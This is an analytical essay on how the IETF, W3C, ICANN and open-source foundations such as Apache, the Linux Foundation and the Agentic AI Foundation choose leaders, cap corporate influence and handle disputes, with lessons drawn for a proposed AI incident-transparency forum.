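The IETF has no members, and so no obvious electorate. Most of its leaders are therefore chosen by a nominating committee with ten voting volunteers, drawn at random. *IAB, IESG, IETF Trust, and IETF LLC Selection, Confirmation, and Recall Process* (Kucherawy, Hinden and Livingood, 2020) sets out the rules, and *Nominating Committee Eligibility* (Duke, 2023) updated the conditions for volunteering. The committee's chair was still applying the 2020 rules in July 2026.

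A person can qualify in any of three ways:

- by attending three of the last five IETF meetings, in person or online;
- by having been a working group's chair or secretary in the past three years;
- by having been an author or editor of at least two RFCs in the past five years.

Sitting leaders cannot volunteer for the nominating committee. The president of the Internet Society appoints its chair, who has no vote on candidates. The committee interviews people in confidence and nominates one candidate for each post. At least seven of the ten volunteers must take part in the vote. Another body then confirms or rejects each candidate. For example, the IAB reviews candidates for the IESG, and the Internet Society's trustees review candidates for the IAB. The 2026–27 committee has 14 posts to fill, including seven on the IESG, according to the IETF's *NomCom 2026–2027* (2026).

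The IETF draws members of its Nominating Committee (NomCom) at random from a list of volunteers. On 8 July 2026, when the list was already public, the chair announced in *NomCom 2026-2027 Volunteer Selection Process* (2026) that the random numbers would come from four upcoming public lotteries in New Zealand, the United States, Europe and Western Australia. After the lotteries, the chair fed the winning numbers into a standard formula that picked names from the list of 168. Anyone with the list and the lottery results can run the formula again to check the draw, and the community had a week to challenge the result.

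No more than two of the ten volunteers may have the same primary affiliation, and this limit changed who was selected in 2026. IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Confirmed 10/10 Volunteers* (2026) records that four of the first ten names came from Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker. The chair kept the first two and skipped the other two, along with a fifth Huawei employee further down the list, so it took 13 names to fill the ten seats.

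### How much the cap protects

Suppose one firm supplies 30 per cent of a large pool. Without a cap, it would win three of the ten seats on average, and three or more about 62 per cent of the time. The cap limits it to two seats and lowers its average to about 1.8.

The cap does much less against firms that work together. Five firms with two seats each could fill all ten without breaking a rule, though they would need to be very lucky or dominate the pool. IETF's *NomCom 2025-2026 Announcement of Eligible Volunteers* (2025) lists 192 people with their affiliations. By those labels, Huawei had 30, Cisco 20, Nokia 15, Juniper 12 and China Mobile nine, together 45 per cent of the pool. These five had a less than one in 3,000 chance of taking every seat. A majority is more realistic. A group with 45 per cent of the pool would win at least six seats about a quarter of the time without the cap,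 and somewhat less often with it. These companies compete with one another, and nothing in the list suggests that they coordinate.

Duke calculates what a deliberate takeover would need. With no cap, one organisation would have to enter 365 people alongside 300 honest volunteers for an even chance of six seats. With the cap, it would need at least two allies, and Duke calculates that three conspiring organisations would need 771 people. That looks too high, because his formula counts the possible committees, whereas the chair draws names in order and skips those over the limit. Under that procedure, about 570 would be enough. Either number would be hard to hide in a pool that normally has fewer than 200 people, and qualifying by attendance takes at least eight months, so the community would have time to notice.

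Affiliation can also be hard to establish. Futurewei, Huawei's American research arm, had another three volunteers in 2025. btw.media reports that the chair that year treated subsidiaries as part of the parent company, but found it harder to assess people who called themselves independent or left their affiliation blank. A consultant may depend on one client for most of her income and still count as independent. The IETF does not routinely check the affiliations people give, but it publishes them so others can.

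A transparency forum could draw a panel in the same way to settle disputes over access, and some open-source software projects have similar limits on employers. But the frontier AI industry is much smaller than the internet equipment industry. With two seats each, the Frontier Model Forum's six members could fill a ten-seat panel. The AI forum would therefore need a limit on developers as a group, and would have to decide who counts as a developer, much as ICANN has to sort its participants into constituencies. The IETF mostly avoids this decision by treating everyone as an individual.

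### Who can afford to take part

Random selection is fair only to the people in the pool. Until the pandemic, attending three meetings meant three trips of about five days each, plus fees. Online attendance now counts towards eligibility, and the IETF has offered ways to attend online without paying. But participants still need time for the work, and many get it from their employers. In a 2021 survey cited by btw.media, 30 per cent of respondents said their job required them to take part, and another 48 per cent said it allowed them to. Only a third of the hours that respondents spent on IETF work were their own time.

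In *Revitalising Global Internet Governance*, a critique for the Tony Blair Institute, McCarthy (2022) writes that internet bodies publish almost everything in English and move their meetings around the world, which makes regular attendance expensive. He also argues that small, dedicated groups can dominate an open process and resist change. Anyone may join an IETF mailing list, but a hospital administrator would have trouble following it, and the IETF promises to consider comments only from people who are "technically competent".

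Judging by the volunteer list, the companies that can spare staff time are large makers of network equipment, many of them American, Chinese or European. RFC authors come from much the same companies and countries. This is partly harmless, since these firms employ the engineers who will have to build whatever the group agrees on. But it also lets the firms decide which problems get years of paid work. The problem would be worse in a transparency forum, because the people with the most to learn from an incident report, such as hospital security staff, have no product that would justify the time spent taking part.

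### Intelligence agencies

Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had tried to influence encryption standards. McCarthy mentions the leaks as evidence that some people who claim to speak for themselves secretly serve an organisation. In the best-known case, the US government's standards agency, not the IETF, standardised a random number generator with a probable back door. But an NSA employee had co-written a 2008 proposal to the IETF that researchers later found would have made the generator easier to exploit. The IETF never adopted the proposal. Another NSA employee co-chaired the cryptography group in the IETF's research arm and kept the post after participants asked for his removal.

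In 2014 the IETF declared that mass surveillance was a technical attack that its protocols should resist, but it did not ban intelligence agencies from taking part. The 2025 volunteers included people from the NSA, the US Defense Department and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and the three from the British agency gave only an initial for a surname. Letting them take part openly seems better than driving them to hide their employer. Because the IETF's process is open, a public copy of the 2008 proposal was available for researchers to examine years later. Outsiders would have no such record if someone misused a confidential incident report.

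### Slow work

QUIC took about six years to go from Google's first draft to a published standard, although Google had working software from the start. McCarthy found that the number of new RFCs had fallen to its level before the dotcom boom. He says this may partly reflect a mature network and the loss of meetings during the pandemic, but he also suggests that the IETF has become more cautious or less relevant. A long wait is tolerable for a protocol that may last for decades. A forum could likewise spend a year agreeing on an incident form, but it would need to decide much faster whether to send out a warning.

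### Do Not Track

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for web pages and browsers, found that an open process can do little when important participants would lose money by complying. Its working group on Do Not Track began in 2011. Although the W3C has paying members, the group argued on a public mailing list and invited outside experts. The technology was simple. A browser would add a short signal to each page request, asking the site not to track the user.

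The group could not agree on what a website should do when it received the signal. Privacy advocates wanted companies to stop collecting data about people's browsing. Advertisers would stop showing targeted adverts but wanted to keep collecting much of the data. In February 2012 the main American advertising alliance promised to honour a browser setting. A few months later, Microsoft announced that its next browser would send the signal by default, and advertisers replied that a default did not express anyone's choice. The alliance left the group in 2013. The W3C closed the group in January 2019 because too few companies had adopted the standard. Safari and Firefox have since dropped the setting.

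A later signal, Global Privacy Control, is technically very similar but has had more effect, because California law requires businesses to obey it. This gave companies a reason to comply, which seven years of open discussion had not done. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case that included an allegation that it had ignored the signal.

### AI crawlers

In January 2025 the IETF set up a working group, AIPREF, to let publishers tell crawlers (programs that collect web pages) how AI companies may use their content. For example, a newspaper could add a line to its website that allows search engines to list its articles but disallows training AI models on them.

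The group expected to finish that year. In September the chairs made a last call, and several participants raised basic objections, as IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) describes. They mainly objected that AI is a technique, not a purpose. Search engines use it throughout, so a ban on "AI" would be like banning a programming language. The group then proposed three categories based on purpose: training foundation models, showing AI output to users, and search.

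Rough consensus worked as intended here, since a good objection stopped a nearly finished document. It also delayed the group, which moved its deadline from August 2025 to August 2026, according to IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*. Minutes from the group's March 2026 session record that it had removed many of the contentious terms and made progress at special meetings but little between them. Keller and Thomson still marked their August 2026 draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, as lacking consensus. The draft had only two remaining categories, training and search. It no longer had a category for AI output, which is a serious loss for publishers because a reader who gets a summary may never visit the site.

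Even a finished standard would leave each AI company free to ignore the preferences, as Keller and Thomson state. They add that preferences are not a security mechanism. Their vocabulary is meant for places where a stated preference has legal force, and it would probably have the most effect there. Elsewhere, it could easily end up widely ignored, as Do Not Track was.

### AI-written contributions

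AI has also started to affect IETF discussions. In February 2026 Nick Hilliard complained that working groups were getting "AI slop" emails, whose senders seemed to be feeding the replies back into a language model. Kathleen Moriarty (2026) asked in *Re: AI slop "contributions" to IETF working groups* whether the IETF's leaders had guidelines in mind. Bob Hinden liked the idea of making authors disclose when they had written a draft with AI. Someone in the same thread predicted that the worst offenders would lie, for instance because an employer pays them a bonus for each RFC.

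By August, Farrell and Feng's *Dealing with LLMs in IETF Discussions* (2026) had set a critical reader's worries beside a practitioner's account of how people already use LLMs. APNIC's *The emerging role of AI in governance discussion* (2026), a post on the Asia-Pacific address registry's blog, described a shift over about two years from a strong presumption against AI-written text to suggestions that careful use may do more good than harm. It favoured disclosure and pointed out that AI can help people whose first language is not English. That is a real gain for the IETF, which works almost entirely in English.

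Rough consensus is in one respect more exposed than voting to misuse of language models. In Resnick's example, the hundred recruits fail because they have nothing to say when the chair asks for reasons. With a language model, each could send a fluent technical argument within minutes, and the chair would have to read them all to see whether any raised a new point. Duke had already warned that one person could attend online under several names and make each of them eligible for the nominating committee. AI agents that can log in to meetings would make this easier. A forum on AI should expect both problems from the start, and might reasonably check the identity of anyone who wants to object or volunteer.

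### An "IETF for AI"

Mallik Tatipamula of Ericsson and Vinton Cerf of Google, one of the designers of the internet's basic protocols, have called for an "IETF for AI". In *What Lessons Can We Learn from the Internet for AI/ML Evolution?*, published in Communications of the ACM, they argue that AI is splitting into incompatible systems and needs common standards for how models and agents communicate. They also want neutral registries for shared resources such as model and agent identifiers.

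Their argument is convincing for agents. If a hospital's booking agent cannot communicate with an insurer's, the hospital and the insurer both lose, so both have a reason to adopt a common protocol. This partly answers Milton Mueller's objection that AI has no equivalent of the domain name system. A register of agents would also help a transparency forum. A hospital that found an unknown agent in its network could look up the agent's identifier and report it to the right developer, unless the agent had disguised itself.

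But Tatipamula and Cerf want systems to work together, which is a different problem from getting companies to disclose what went wrong. An engineer who doubts an internet standard can build it and quickly find out whether it works with other people's software. If it does not, companies can refuse to use it. Members cannot test a pool of confidential reports this way. A developer could leave its worst incident out of a report without breaking anyone else's software. The other members might rely on that report for years, until a victim, a former employee or an inspector with access to the logs discovered the omission.

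## ICANN

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates the domain name system, which turns a name such as wikipedia.org into the numerical address of a computer. The root zone, at the top of the system, is a single list of the endings a name can have, such as .org and .uk, and of the organisations that run them, called registries. Companies called registrars sell individual names to the public. ICANN decides which new endings enter the root zone. It also uses contracts with the registries and registrars of generic endings, such as .org, to impose rules that its participants have agreed.

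Unlike the IETF, ICANN reserves seats for constituencies. In July 2024, Sam Altman called ICANN a "potential model" for governing AI, according to Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024). ICANN dates from 1998, so its rules have been in use long enough for problems to appear.

### Who gets a seat

The board has 16 voting directors. ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023) divide the seats as follows.

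| Who chooses | Seats |
|---|---|
| Nominating Committee, with delegates from the groups below and from technical bodies | 8 |
| Address registries, which hand out numerical addresses | 2 |
| Country-code registries, such as those for .uk and .de | 2 |
| Generic-names group: registries, registrars, businesses and non-profits | 2 |
| At-Large, for individual internet users | 1 |
| ICANN's president, automatically | 1 |

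No government official can be a director. Each of five world regions must have at least one director, and none can have more than five, not counting the president. Directors must act for ICANN as a whole, not for the group that chose them.

The Nominating Committee fills half the board, so its membership matters a great deal. The IETF chooses its nominating committee by lot, whereas ICANN's constituencies send delegates. At-Large sends five. The generic-names group sends seven, of whom six come from registries, registrars, internet providers, intellectual property owners and other businesses, and one from consumer and civil society groups.

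The council that manages policy for generic domain endings has 20 voting members in two houses. Registries and registrars, the companies bound by ICANN's contracts, hold six of the seven votes in one house. Commercial and non-commercial users hold six votes each in the other. The Nominating Committee appoints one more member to each house. Most motions need a majority in both houses, so a proposal could fail with 16 of the 20 votes if it won all 13 in the users' house but only three in the companies' house.

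The companies' veto has a rationale, since they have to carry out the policies and know what they cost. But AI developers with their own house could block any reporting rule they disliked. It would be safer to give them enough votes to influence a decision but not to block it, as SCSP's proposal does by giving companies a third of the votes.

### What governments can do

Any national government can join the Governmental Advisory Committee, which sends a non-voting liaison to the board. The board must consider the committee's advice and explain any decision to act against it. If no member of the committee formally objects, the advice counts as consensus advice, and the board can reject it only if 60 per cent of the directors, or ten of the 16, vote to do so. The board and the committee must then look for a compromise, but if they find none, the board's decision stands.

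A single government can therefore keep the committee from using its strongest power. In April 2013 the United States blocked the committee from objecting to Amazon's bid for .amazon, a name that also mattered to Brazil and Peru. Three months later the United States stopped blocking the objection, and the committee advised against the bid.

Few governments would accept such a limited role in AI. Charles Mok points out in *Does the Multistakeholder Model Work?* (2026) that most knew almost nothing about the internet when ICANN began, but now see AI as a matter of industrial competition and national security. A transparency forum would probably have to give governments votes, but it could still copy ICANN's rule that the board must publicly explain why it went against their advice.

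### Who pays

ICANN charges registries a standard fee of 25.8 cents, and registrars 20 cents, for each year a generic domain name is registered. According to its *Finance and Planning Update* (2026), ICANN expects $165 million for ordinary operations in the year from July 2026, and it had $548 million under management in April. ICANN's *FY26 Budget* (2025) describes how it raised the fees for registries, and then for registrars, when its income stopped growing.

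About 98 per cent of ICANN's operating funds come from companies that hold contracts for generic domain names. This figure is from BTW Media, an outlet promoted by Lu Heng, a businessman whose company sued Africa's address registry, but it can be calculated from ICANN's published budget. The address registries pay about $0.8 million, or half a per cent of the total, and still choose two directors. A forum could also allocate board seats independently of funding. Copying ICANN's steady income would be much harder, because a forum has nothing comparable to sell.

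### The end of American oversight

Until 2016, ICANN managed the root zone under a contract with the US Commerce Department. The contract let the department discipline ICANN, because it could award the work to another organization. In March 2014, after Edward Snowden's revelations had made American control of the internet harder to defend, the department announced that it would give up its oversight role, but it refused to hand that role to another government or an intergovernmental body.

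ICANN's participants spent the next two years deciding who would discipline the board in place of the US government. Their working group, CCWG-Accountability, listed new powers for themselves in *Annex 04* (2016). Four American states sued to stop the handover, but a federal judge refused to block it, and the government's contract with ICANN lapsed on 1 October 2016.

The new powers belong to the Empowered Community, which consists of the address registries, the country-code registries, the generic-names group, At-Large and the governments' committee. It can reject budgets, strategic plans and ordinary bylaw changes. It can also remove individual directors or the whole board except the president, and it can take ICANN to court. The board needs its approval to change the most important bylaws. According to Domain Incite, a domain-industry news site, a decision needs at least three groups in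 favour and no more than one against, and some need four in favour. The governments' committee loses its vote when the dispute is about a board decision that followed its consensus advice.

These powers are hard to use. The bylaws require regular reviews of ICANN's accountability, and the last one reported in 2020. On 3 May 2026 the board approved an amendment that would keep the reviews on hold for up to two more years. At-Large petitioned to reject it. ALAC's *Rejection Action Petition Notice* (2026) calculates that the next review might not report until September 2029. At-Large also accused ICANN of neglecting the reviews in favour of a new round of domain endings, which would bring in revenue.

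The petition needed another group's support within about a week to proceed. No group supported it, and it lapsed on 9 June (Empowered Community Administration, *Rejection Process Termination Notice*, 2026). The address registries' organisation, the ASO, had asked for views in all five of its regions and received no comments in favour (ASO, 2026).

The other groups may have thought a pause was sensible, since ICANN was already redesigning the reviews. The Stimson Center reported that people at ICANN's October 2025 meeting in Dublin were already asking whether the reviews led to real change. The Empowered Community does handle routine business, and in July it approved two changes to the protected bylaws, according to the Empowered Community Administration's *Empowered Community Approval Notice* (2026). But the board has an advantage when volunteers have only days to find allies against a technical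 amendment.

A less famous ICANN rule, which requires the board to publish its resolutions within two business days, may be more useful to a transparency forum. The rule exempts personnel matters, some legal matters and information protected by law or contract. The board can withhold anything else only if three quarters of the directors voting agree, and it must give the reason in general terms. A forum could similarly publish incident reports by default and require a recorded vote to keep one secret.

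### The Independent Review Process and .africa

Anyone harmed when ICANN breaks its own rules can ask for an Independent Review Process, a form of arbitration. The best-known case began in 2012, when DotConnectAfrica, led by Sophia Bekele, and a South African registry supported by the African Union both applied to run .africa. In April 2013 ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee gave consensus advice against DotConnectAfrica's application, and ICANN's board stopped it.

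The case went through these stages, some of which work differently now:

1. ICANN and the claimant can try to settle. Under the current rules, a claimant who does not take part in good faith and then loses must pay ICANN's legal costs.
2. The claimant files a written claim. DotConnectAfrica filed in October 2013, arguing that the board had broken the bylaws in the way it handled the application. At that time a claimant could challenge only the board's actions, but the current rules also cover staff.
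3. Each side chooses one panellist, and those two choose a third. They are now supposed to come from a standing panel of at least seven legal experts.
4. The claimant can ask for an emergency order. In May 2014 the panel told ICANN not to hand .africa to the rival before it had ruled.
5. The panel examines the facts afresh and publishes a reasoned decision. The current target is six months. DotConnectAfrica waited until July 2015, when the panel found that the board had accepted the governments' advice without finding out the reasons for it, and had broken its bylaws.
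6. ICANN's board responds in public. Either side can now appeal to the full standing panel within 60 days, and if the board rejects a ruling, the claimant can ask a court to enforce it.

The panel recommended that ICANN let DotConnectAfrica's application for .africa continue, but it did not award the domain to anyone. ICANN resumed the application, found that it lacked the required support from African governments, and rejected it again. The rival registry launched .africa in 2017.

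DotConnectAfrica also sued in California. It had told the panel that applicants had given up their right to sue, so the review was their only remedy. The California courts held that it therefore could not sue, and an appeal court upheld this in 2021. Bekele argues in CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory* that this rule kept evidence of staff misconduct from reaching a trial. She led the losing applicant, so she is an interested party, though the panel did find that ICANN had broken its rules.

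Bekele lists other claimants who won their cases but gained little. The applicant for .inc, .llc and .llp won its case and $235,000 in costs, but ICANN still denied its applications. Amazon, however, won a review in 2017 and eventually got .amazon, so Bekele goes too far in concluding that winners get no meaningful remedy. The review process is better at showing that ICANN decided something badly than at changing the result, which is also true of many courts that review government decisions.

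It is also slow and expensive. Bekele puts the legal fees for a case in the millions of dollars, and a hospital that wanted to see an incident report could not wait 21 months for a ruling. The emergency stage would suit a forum better. Under ICANN's rules, a single panellist can hear an urgent request, and panels can keep trade secrets confidential. A developer could show this panellist the unfixed flaw it did not want to describe to the other members, and the panellist could decide whether the report should stay secret.

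### The sale of .org

In November 2019 the Internet Society announced that it would sell the Public Interest Registry, the non-profit that runs .org, to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm. The price was $1.135 billion. The registry's surplus paid for much of the Internet Society's work, including its support for the IETF, and the Society wanted an endowment that would not depend on domain sales. ICANN had removed the limits on .org prices a few months earlier, and a former ICANN chief executive was advising Ethos.

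Many of .org's roughly ten million names belonged to charities and campaign groups, which feared that a private owner would raise prices or take down critics' websites under government pressure. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and NTEN, an association for non-profits' technology staff, led the opposition. The Girl Scouts, the Wikimedia Foundation and several members of Congress also objected. Ethos offered to limit price rises to an average of 10 per cent a year for eight years and to set up a council to protect free expression.

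The change of control needed ICANN's approval under its contract with the registry. *ICANN’s (Un)empowered Community* (2019), a blog post from that month, discussed some participants' hope that the Empowered Community could stop the deal. But the community's power over asset sales covers only ICANN's own assets, and the registry belonged to the Internet Society. The community could have threatened to remove the board, but that was a drastic way to influence one contract. Domain Incite's *ICANN refuses to release more info on .org deal* describes the community's real functions since 2016 as approving board appointments and rubber-stamping the budget.

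Xavier Becerra, California's attorney general, made the most effective intervention. ICANN is a Californian public-benefit corporation, so the attorney general supervises it. He demanded documents in January 2020. In April, shortly before the board was due to decide, he sent a letter urging it to reject the sale. He criticised Ethos's opaque ownership and the $360 million loan that the registry would have to repay, and warned that his office would take whatever action was needed. ICANN refused consent on 30 April, citing the debt, the loss of non-profit status and his letter among its reasons. The public campaign had also put pressure on the board, so nobody can tell whether it would have refused without him.

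In this case, ICANN's legal home in California protected charities around the world. But only Californians elect their attorney general, and one who favoured the buyer could have stayed silent. The 2016 handover ended the Commerce Department's role but left ICANN under Californian law. An AI forum in California would be in a similar position, with the added difficulty that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered there. These companies would have good reason to lobby the attorney general, who would know the industry well.

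### The collapse of AFRINIC

Numerical addresses must be unique too, and five regional registries allocate them. Africa's registry is AFRINIC, a non-profit company in Mauritius whose members are mostly network operators. Between 2013 and 2016 it allocated about 6.2 million addresses to Cloud Innovation, a company registered in the Seychelles and run by Lu Heng. These addresses were running out worldwide, and the block's market value rose to more than $100 million. Cloud Innovation leased many of the addresses to customers outside Africa.

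AFRINIC decided that this broke its agreement with the company and moved to take the addresses back. Cloud Innovation denied any breach and sued. In July 2021 a court in Mauritius froze up to $50 million in AFRINIC's bank accounts while it considered the company's claim for damages, and AFRINIC struggled to pay its staff. Further lawsuits held up board elections. By 2022 the board had too few directors left to make valid decisions, and in 2023 the court put a receiver in charge. The receiver held an election in June 2025 but annulled it after a dispute over proxy votes. Members elected a new board in September 2025. Some ordinary business had resumed by June 2026, when the registries were using all five of their mailing lists, including AFRINIC's, to ask about At-Large's petition.

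Africa's regional registry had no working board for about three years, though African networks kept their addresses throughout. ICANN could do little because its 2001 policy for recognising regional registries had no procedure for replacing one that failed.

A forum could face the same trouble if it expelled a developer or published a report that the developer considered false, and the developer would have far more money for lawyers. Before choosing a host country, the founders could ask it for a law that protects the forum's accounts and good-faith decisions from such court orders. They could also copy ICANN's rule that directors stay in office until their successors take over, which would have made it harder for lawsuits to empty AFRINIC's board.

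Lu has since become a critic of the whole multi-stakeholder model. In CircleID's *The Multi-Stakeholder Mirage*, he argues that attending a meeting doesn't give anyone the authority to decide for people who stayed away. ICANN's March 2026 meeting had 2,195 participants, but sessions averaged only 47 people in the room. At-Large's 15-member committee is supposed to speak for billions of users. Lu wants registries to keep accurate records and leave commercial decisions to network operators, who bear the losses when a registry makes a mistake. This would suit his address-leasing business, but he is right about attendance. His remedy would work badly in AI, where leaving decisions to operators would put developers in charge of reporting incidents whose victims are often other people.

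### Mok and Bekele on AI

In early 2026, Mok and Bekele debated whether ICANN could be a model for AI. Bekele's stake is clear from the .africa case. Mok has ties to the other side as a trustee of the Internet Society and a member of ICANN's Nominating Committee.

Mok argued in CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?* that ICANN grew out of unusually lucky circumstances. The internet was just becoming commercial, the US government wanted to hand over its administration, and engineers already had working institutions. People also wanted a single internet. Hardly anyone wants a single AI, since most countries would like more suppliers to choose from and many want their own systems. Mok still thought AI governance should borrow the practice of sharing power with people outside governments and large companies.

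Bekele read this as a defence of ICANN and responded by citing its record of disputes. She wanted a future AI institution to examine the conduct of staff as well as boards, keep procedural rules from suppressing evidence, and include poorer countries in writing the rules. ICANN's current process already covers staff, which partly meets the first demand. The other two are reasonable for any AI forum, particularly one that begins with a lunch for G7 countries.

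Mok replied that he had never offered ICANN as a model and agreed with much of what she said. Bekele then quoted a July 2024 LinkedIn post by Mok that called ICANN a "potential model". The post's opening sentence appears word for word in Altman's article of that month, so Mok may just have been quoting Altman. In the end, both rejected ICANN as a template. Their remaining disagreement was about civil society, which Mok thought ICANN had at least included from the start and Bekele thought it had often shut out.

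### Why ICANN's contracts bind

If a registry breaks its contract to run a generic domain ending, ICANN can ultimately give the ending to another registry. Once the root zone changes, browsers everywhere look up those names at the new registry, and the old one can no longer sell them. A registry could set up a rival root zone, but almost nobody would use it, because a name is of little use if it leads different people to different websites. ICANN can therefore collect fees and impose rules without any government authority.

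An AI developer that left a transparency forum would not suffer a comparable loss. Its models would work as well as before, and most of its customers would not notice. Mueller's objection to global AI governance is strongest on this point.

ICANN's accounts show how little it collects where its leverage is weak. Country-code registries generally owe their position to their own countries, and many have no contract that obliges them to pay ICANN. ICANN could hardly remove Germany's .de domain from the internet over an unpaid bill. At the rate generic registries pay, .de's more than 17 million names would bring in over $4 million a year, but ICANN expects $2.1 million from all country-code registries combined. Developers would probably treat a voluntary AI forum much as these registries treat ICANN, paying and cooperating as far as they choose.

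Governments could supply the missing leverage by law, for example by letting developers sell to hospitals or public agencies only if they report incidents to the forum. Altman's offer of access to models would not give the forum leverage over developers, because it rewards countries. The register of AI agents that Tatipamula and Cerf want comes closer to a root zone. If banks and hospitals refused to deal with unregistered agents, developers would need to register theirs, and the register's operator could require incident reporting in the contract.

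## Open-source foundations

Programmers who disagree with the managers of an open-source project can leave and take nearly everything with them, because the licence lets anyone copy, change and republish the code. A registry in a dispute with ICANN cannot move its part of the root zone in this way. Competing companies often rely on the same open-source code, so they want a neutral body to control the trademark, the money and the rules. The Apache Software Foundation and the Linux Foundation both do this, but Apache admits only individuals as members, while the Linux Foundation sells membership to companies.

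### Apache's members are people

The Apache Software Foundation is an American charity that has looked after open-source projects since 1999. A newcomer to a project starts by sending in corrections. If her work is good, the project's developers make her a committer, who can change the code directly, and they may later put her on the committee that runs the project. After some years, the foundation's members may elect her as a member by simple majority in a secret ballot. Campaigning would hurt her chances, since the foundation's culture, as it tells newcomers, "frowns on individuals asking to be made a member". The members elect nine directors from among themselves, but each project's committee makes its own technical decisions.

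Apache committers vote on changes by email, writing +1 for yes and -1 for no. A single -1 blocks a change to the code if it comes with a technical reason, and the change normally waits until someone persuades the objector or rewrites the code. At the IETF, by contrast, a chair can decide that the group has answered an objection and move on. *No Jerks Allowed*, an old set of slides about Apache, points out that nobody can veto a release. Publishing a new version takes three votes in favour, and more for than against.

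A transparency forum could use the same split. It could let a single member with a good reason block a change to the incident form, which everyone would have to use for years, but not the publication of a report. The company with the strongest reason to object to a report would usually be the one it is about.

Companies can sponsor Apache but cannot buy a seat on its board. *How the Apache Software Foundation selects open source projects*, written by one of its directors in 2021, says that a person's employer usually goes unstated, "and it doesn't matter". It did matter for Cassandra, an Apache database. By 2016 the company DataStax employed many of Cassandra's main developers, and Apache's board objected that it had too much control. A founder of DataStax stepped down as the project's chair, and the company moved much of its effort to its own commercial version. Apache had defended its independence,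 but the next major version of Cassandra did not come out until 2021. When a body that depends on one employer limits that employer's influence, it can also lose the employer's labour.

Meshed Insights' *Large-Scale Governance* (2016) concedes that people occasionally "game" Apache's rules, and explains why some projects stay away. Every project must use Apache's own licence and go through an entry process in which everything about the project is open to discussion, which is hard for a project that already has a large community. Apache also has little money. A handful of volunteers were maintaining Log4j, an Apache project that companies all over the world had built into their products, when researchers found a severe flaw in it in 2021.

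### The Linux Foundation's members are companies

The Linux Foundation is a 501(c)(6), the same kind of non-profit as the Frontier Model Forum. Its top membership tier has long cost $500,000 a year and includes a board seat. The foundation took in close to $300 million in 2024, compared with a few million dollars a year at Apache. It pays Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, to keep working on the project. The companies on the board control the budget, but they cannot order Torvalds to accept their code.

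Many of the Linux Foundation's projects belong to smaller foundations inside it, each with its own board, charter and fees. A company usually has to join the Linux Foundation before joining one of them. The Linux Foundation also keeps some control over these smaller foundations. For example, the PyTorch Foundation, which looks after a popular toolkit for building AI models, needs the Linux Foundation's approval to change its charter.

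The sub-foundations differ in how much influence they give paying members. At the LF AI & Data Foundation (2024), only top-tier companies can supply the chair or the treasurer. The foundation's *Technical Advisory Council (TAC)* rules give one vote to each top-tier company and one to each hosted project, so developers who pay nothing still have a say. The *TAC Charter* of PQCA, an alliance working on quantum-resistant encryption, allows at most seven top-tier companies on the technical council and reserves a seat for an academic. These details matter more than the general promise to keep money and technical decisions apart, because a company that cannot give orders to programmers may still choose the people who decide which projects the foundation accepts.

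The parent foundation has also reduced the say of people who do not represent companies. Until January 2016, its individual supporters could elect two directors. The board then changed the bylaws so that it chose the community directors itself. Shortly before the change, Karen Sandler had said she would stand for election. She ran a charity that was backing a licensing lawsuit against VMware, a corporate member of the foundation. The foundation said it was following the practice of similar organisations, and nobody has shown that her candidacy prompted the change. But a board made up mostly of paying companies could abolish the elected seats without asking the people who voted for them. A forum that wants civil society seats on its board should require civil society's consent to remove them.

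### A limit for each employer

Kubernetes, which companies use to run software across many computers, belongs to another Linux Foundation body but elects its own leaders. Google created it and gave it away in 2015. Contributors elect a seven-member steering committee to two-year terms, according to Kubernetes' *Announcing the 2025 Steering Committee Election Results* (2025). The committee handles rules and money, and Kubernetes' charter for it requires it to hand all technical work to special interest groups.

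No company may hold more than a third of the seats on the Kubernetes steering committee, which means two of the seven. If three people from one employer win, the one with the fewest votes drops out. The rule also applies between elections, so if one company buys another and their employees now hold three seats, somebody has to resign. Knative, a related project, also allows two seats per employer and counts two companies as one if one owns the other. *Risk of excessive DE-CIX influence on PeeringDB* (Wodarek, 2026) recommended the Kubernetes rule to PeeringDB, a directory of internet networks, where some members worried about an exchange operator having two people on the board.

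Kubernetes currently meets the limit easily. Its *Steering* list for November 2026 has seven people from seven employers, including one from Google. But removing a member takes six of the seven votes, so two members from the same employer could always block each other's removal. A forum with employer limits should bar members from voting on a coworker's removal and count only the other members' votes.

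### The Agentic AI Foundation

In December 2025, AI companies used the Linux Foundation's model for their own projects. Block, a payments company, had asked the Linux Foundation for a neutral home for goose, its open-source coding agent. Anthropic wanted the same for its Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI applications to outside data and tools. The two companies decided to share one foundation, and OpenAI joined with AGENTS.md, a format for instructions that coding agents read, according to The Stack.

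The Agentic AI Foundation charges these annual fees to companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation. Others pay between $5,000 and $20,000 more.

| Tier | Annual fee | Place on the board |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum (limit of eight, all taken) | $350,000 | One seat each |
| Gold | $200,000 | One elected seat for the whole tier |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by number of employees | None |
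| Associate (non-profits, universities, public bodies) | Free | None, and no vote |

The founding platinum members of the Agentic AI Foundation were Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In July 2026, the foundation's *Governing Board* list included directors from all of them except Block, and one from Shopify representing the gold members. AWS supplied the chair and Google the treasurer.

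The Agentic AI Foundation had announced about 50 gold members by October. At list price, they pay about $10 million a year in total and get one director, while the eight platinum members pay $2.8 million and get eight. Gold members therefore supply most of the money from the top two tiers but have very little of the power, mainly because they joined after the platinum places were filled. In April 2026, the foundation's *Members* page offered platinum companies "influence" over strategy, the budget and new projects. It now offers them "direct input", but the board seat is the same.

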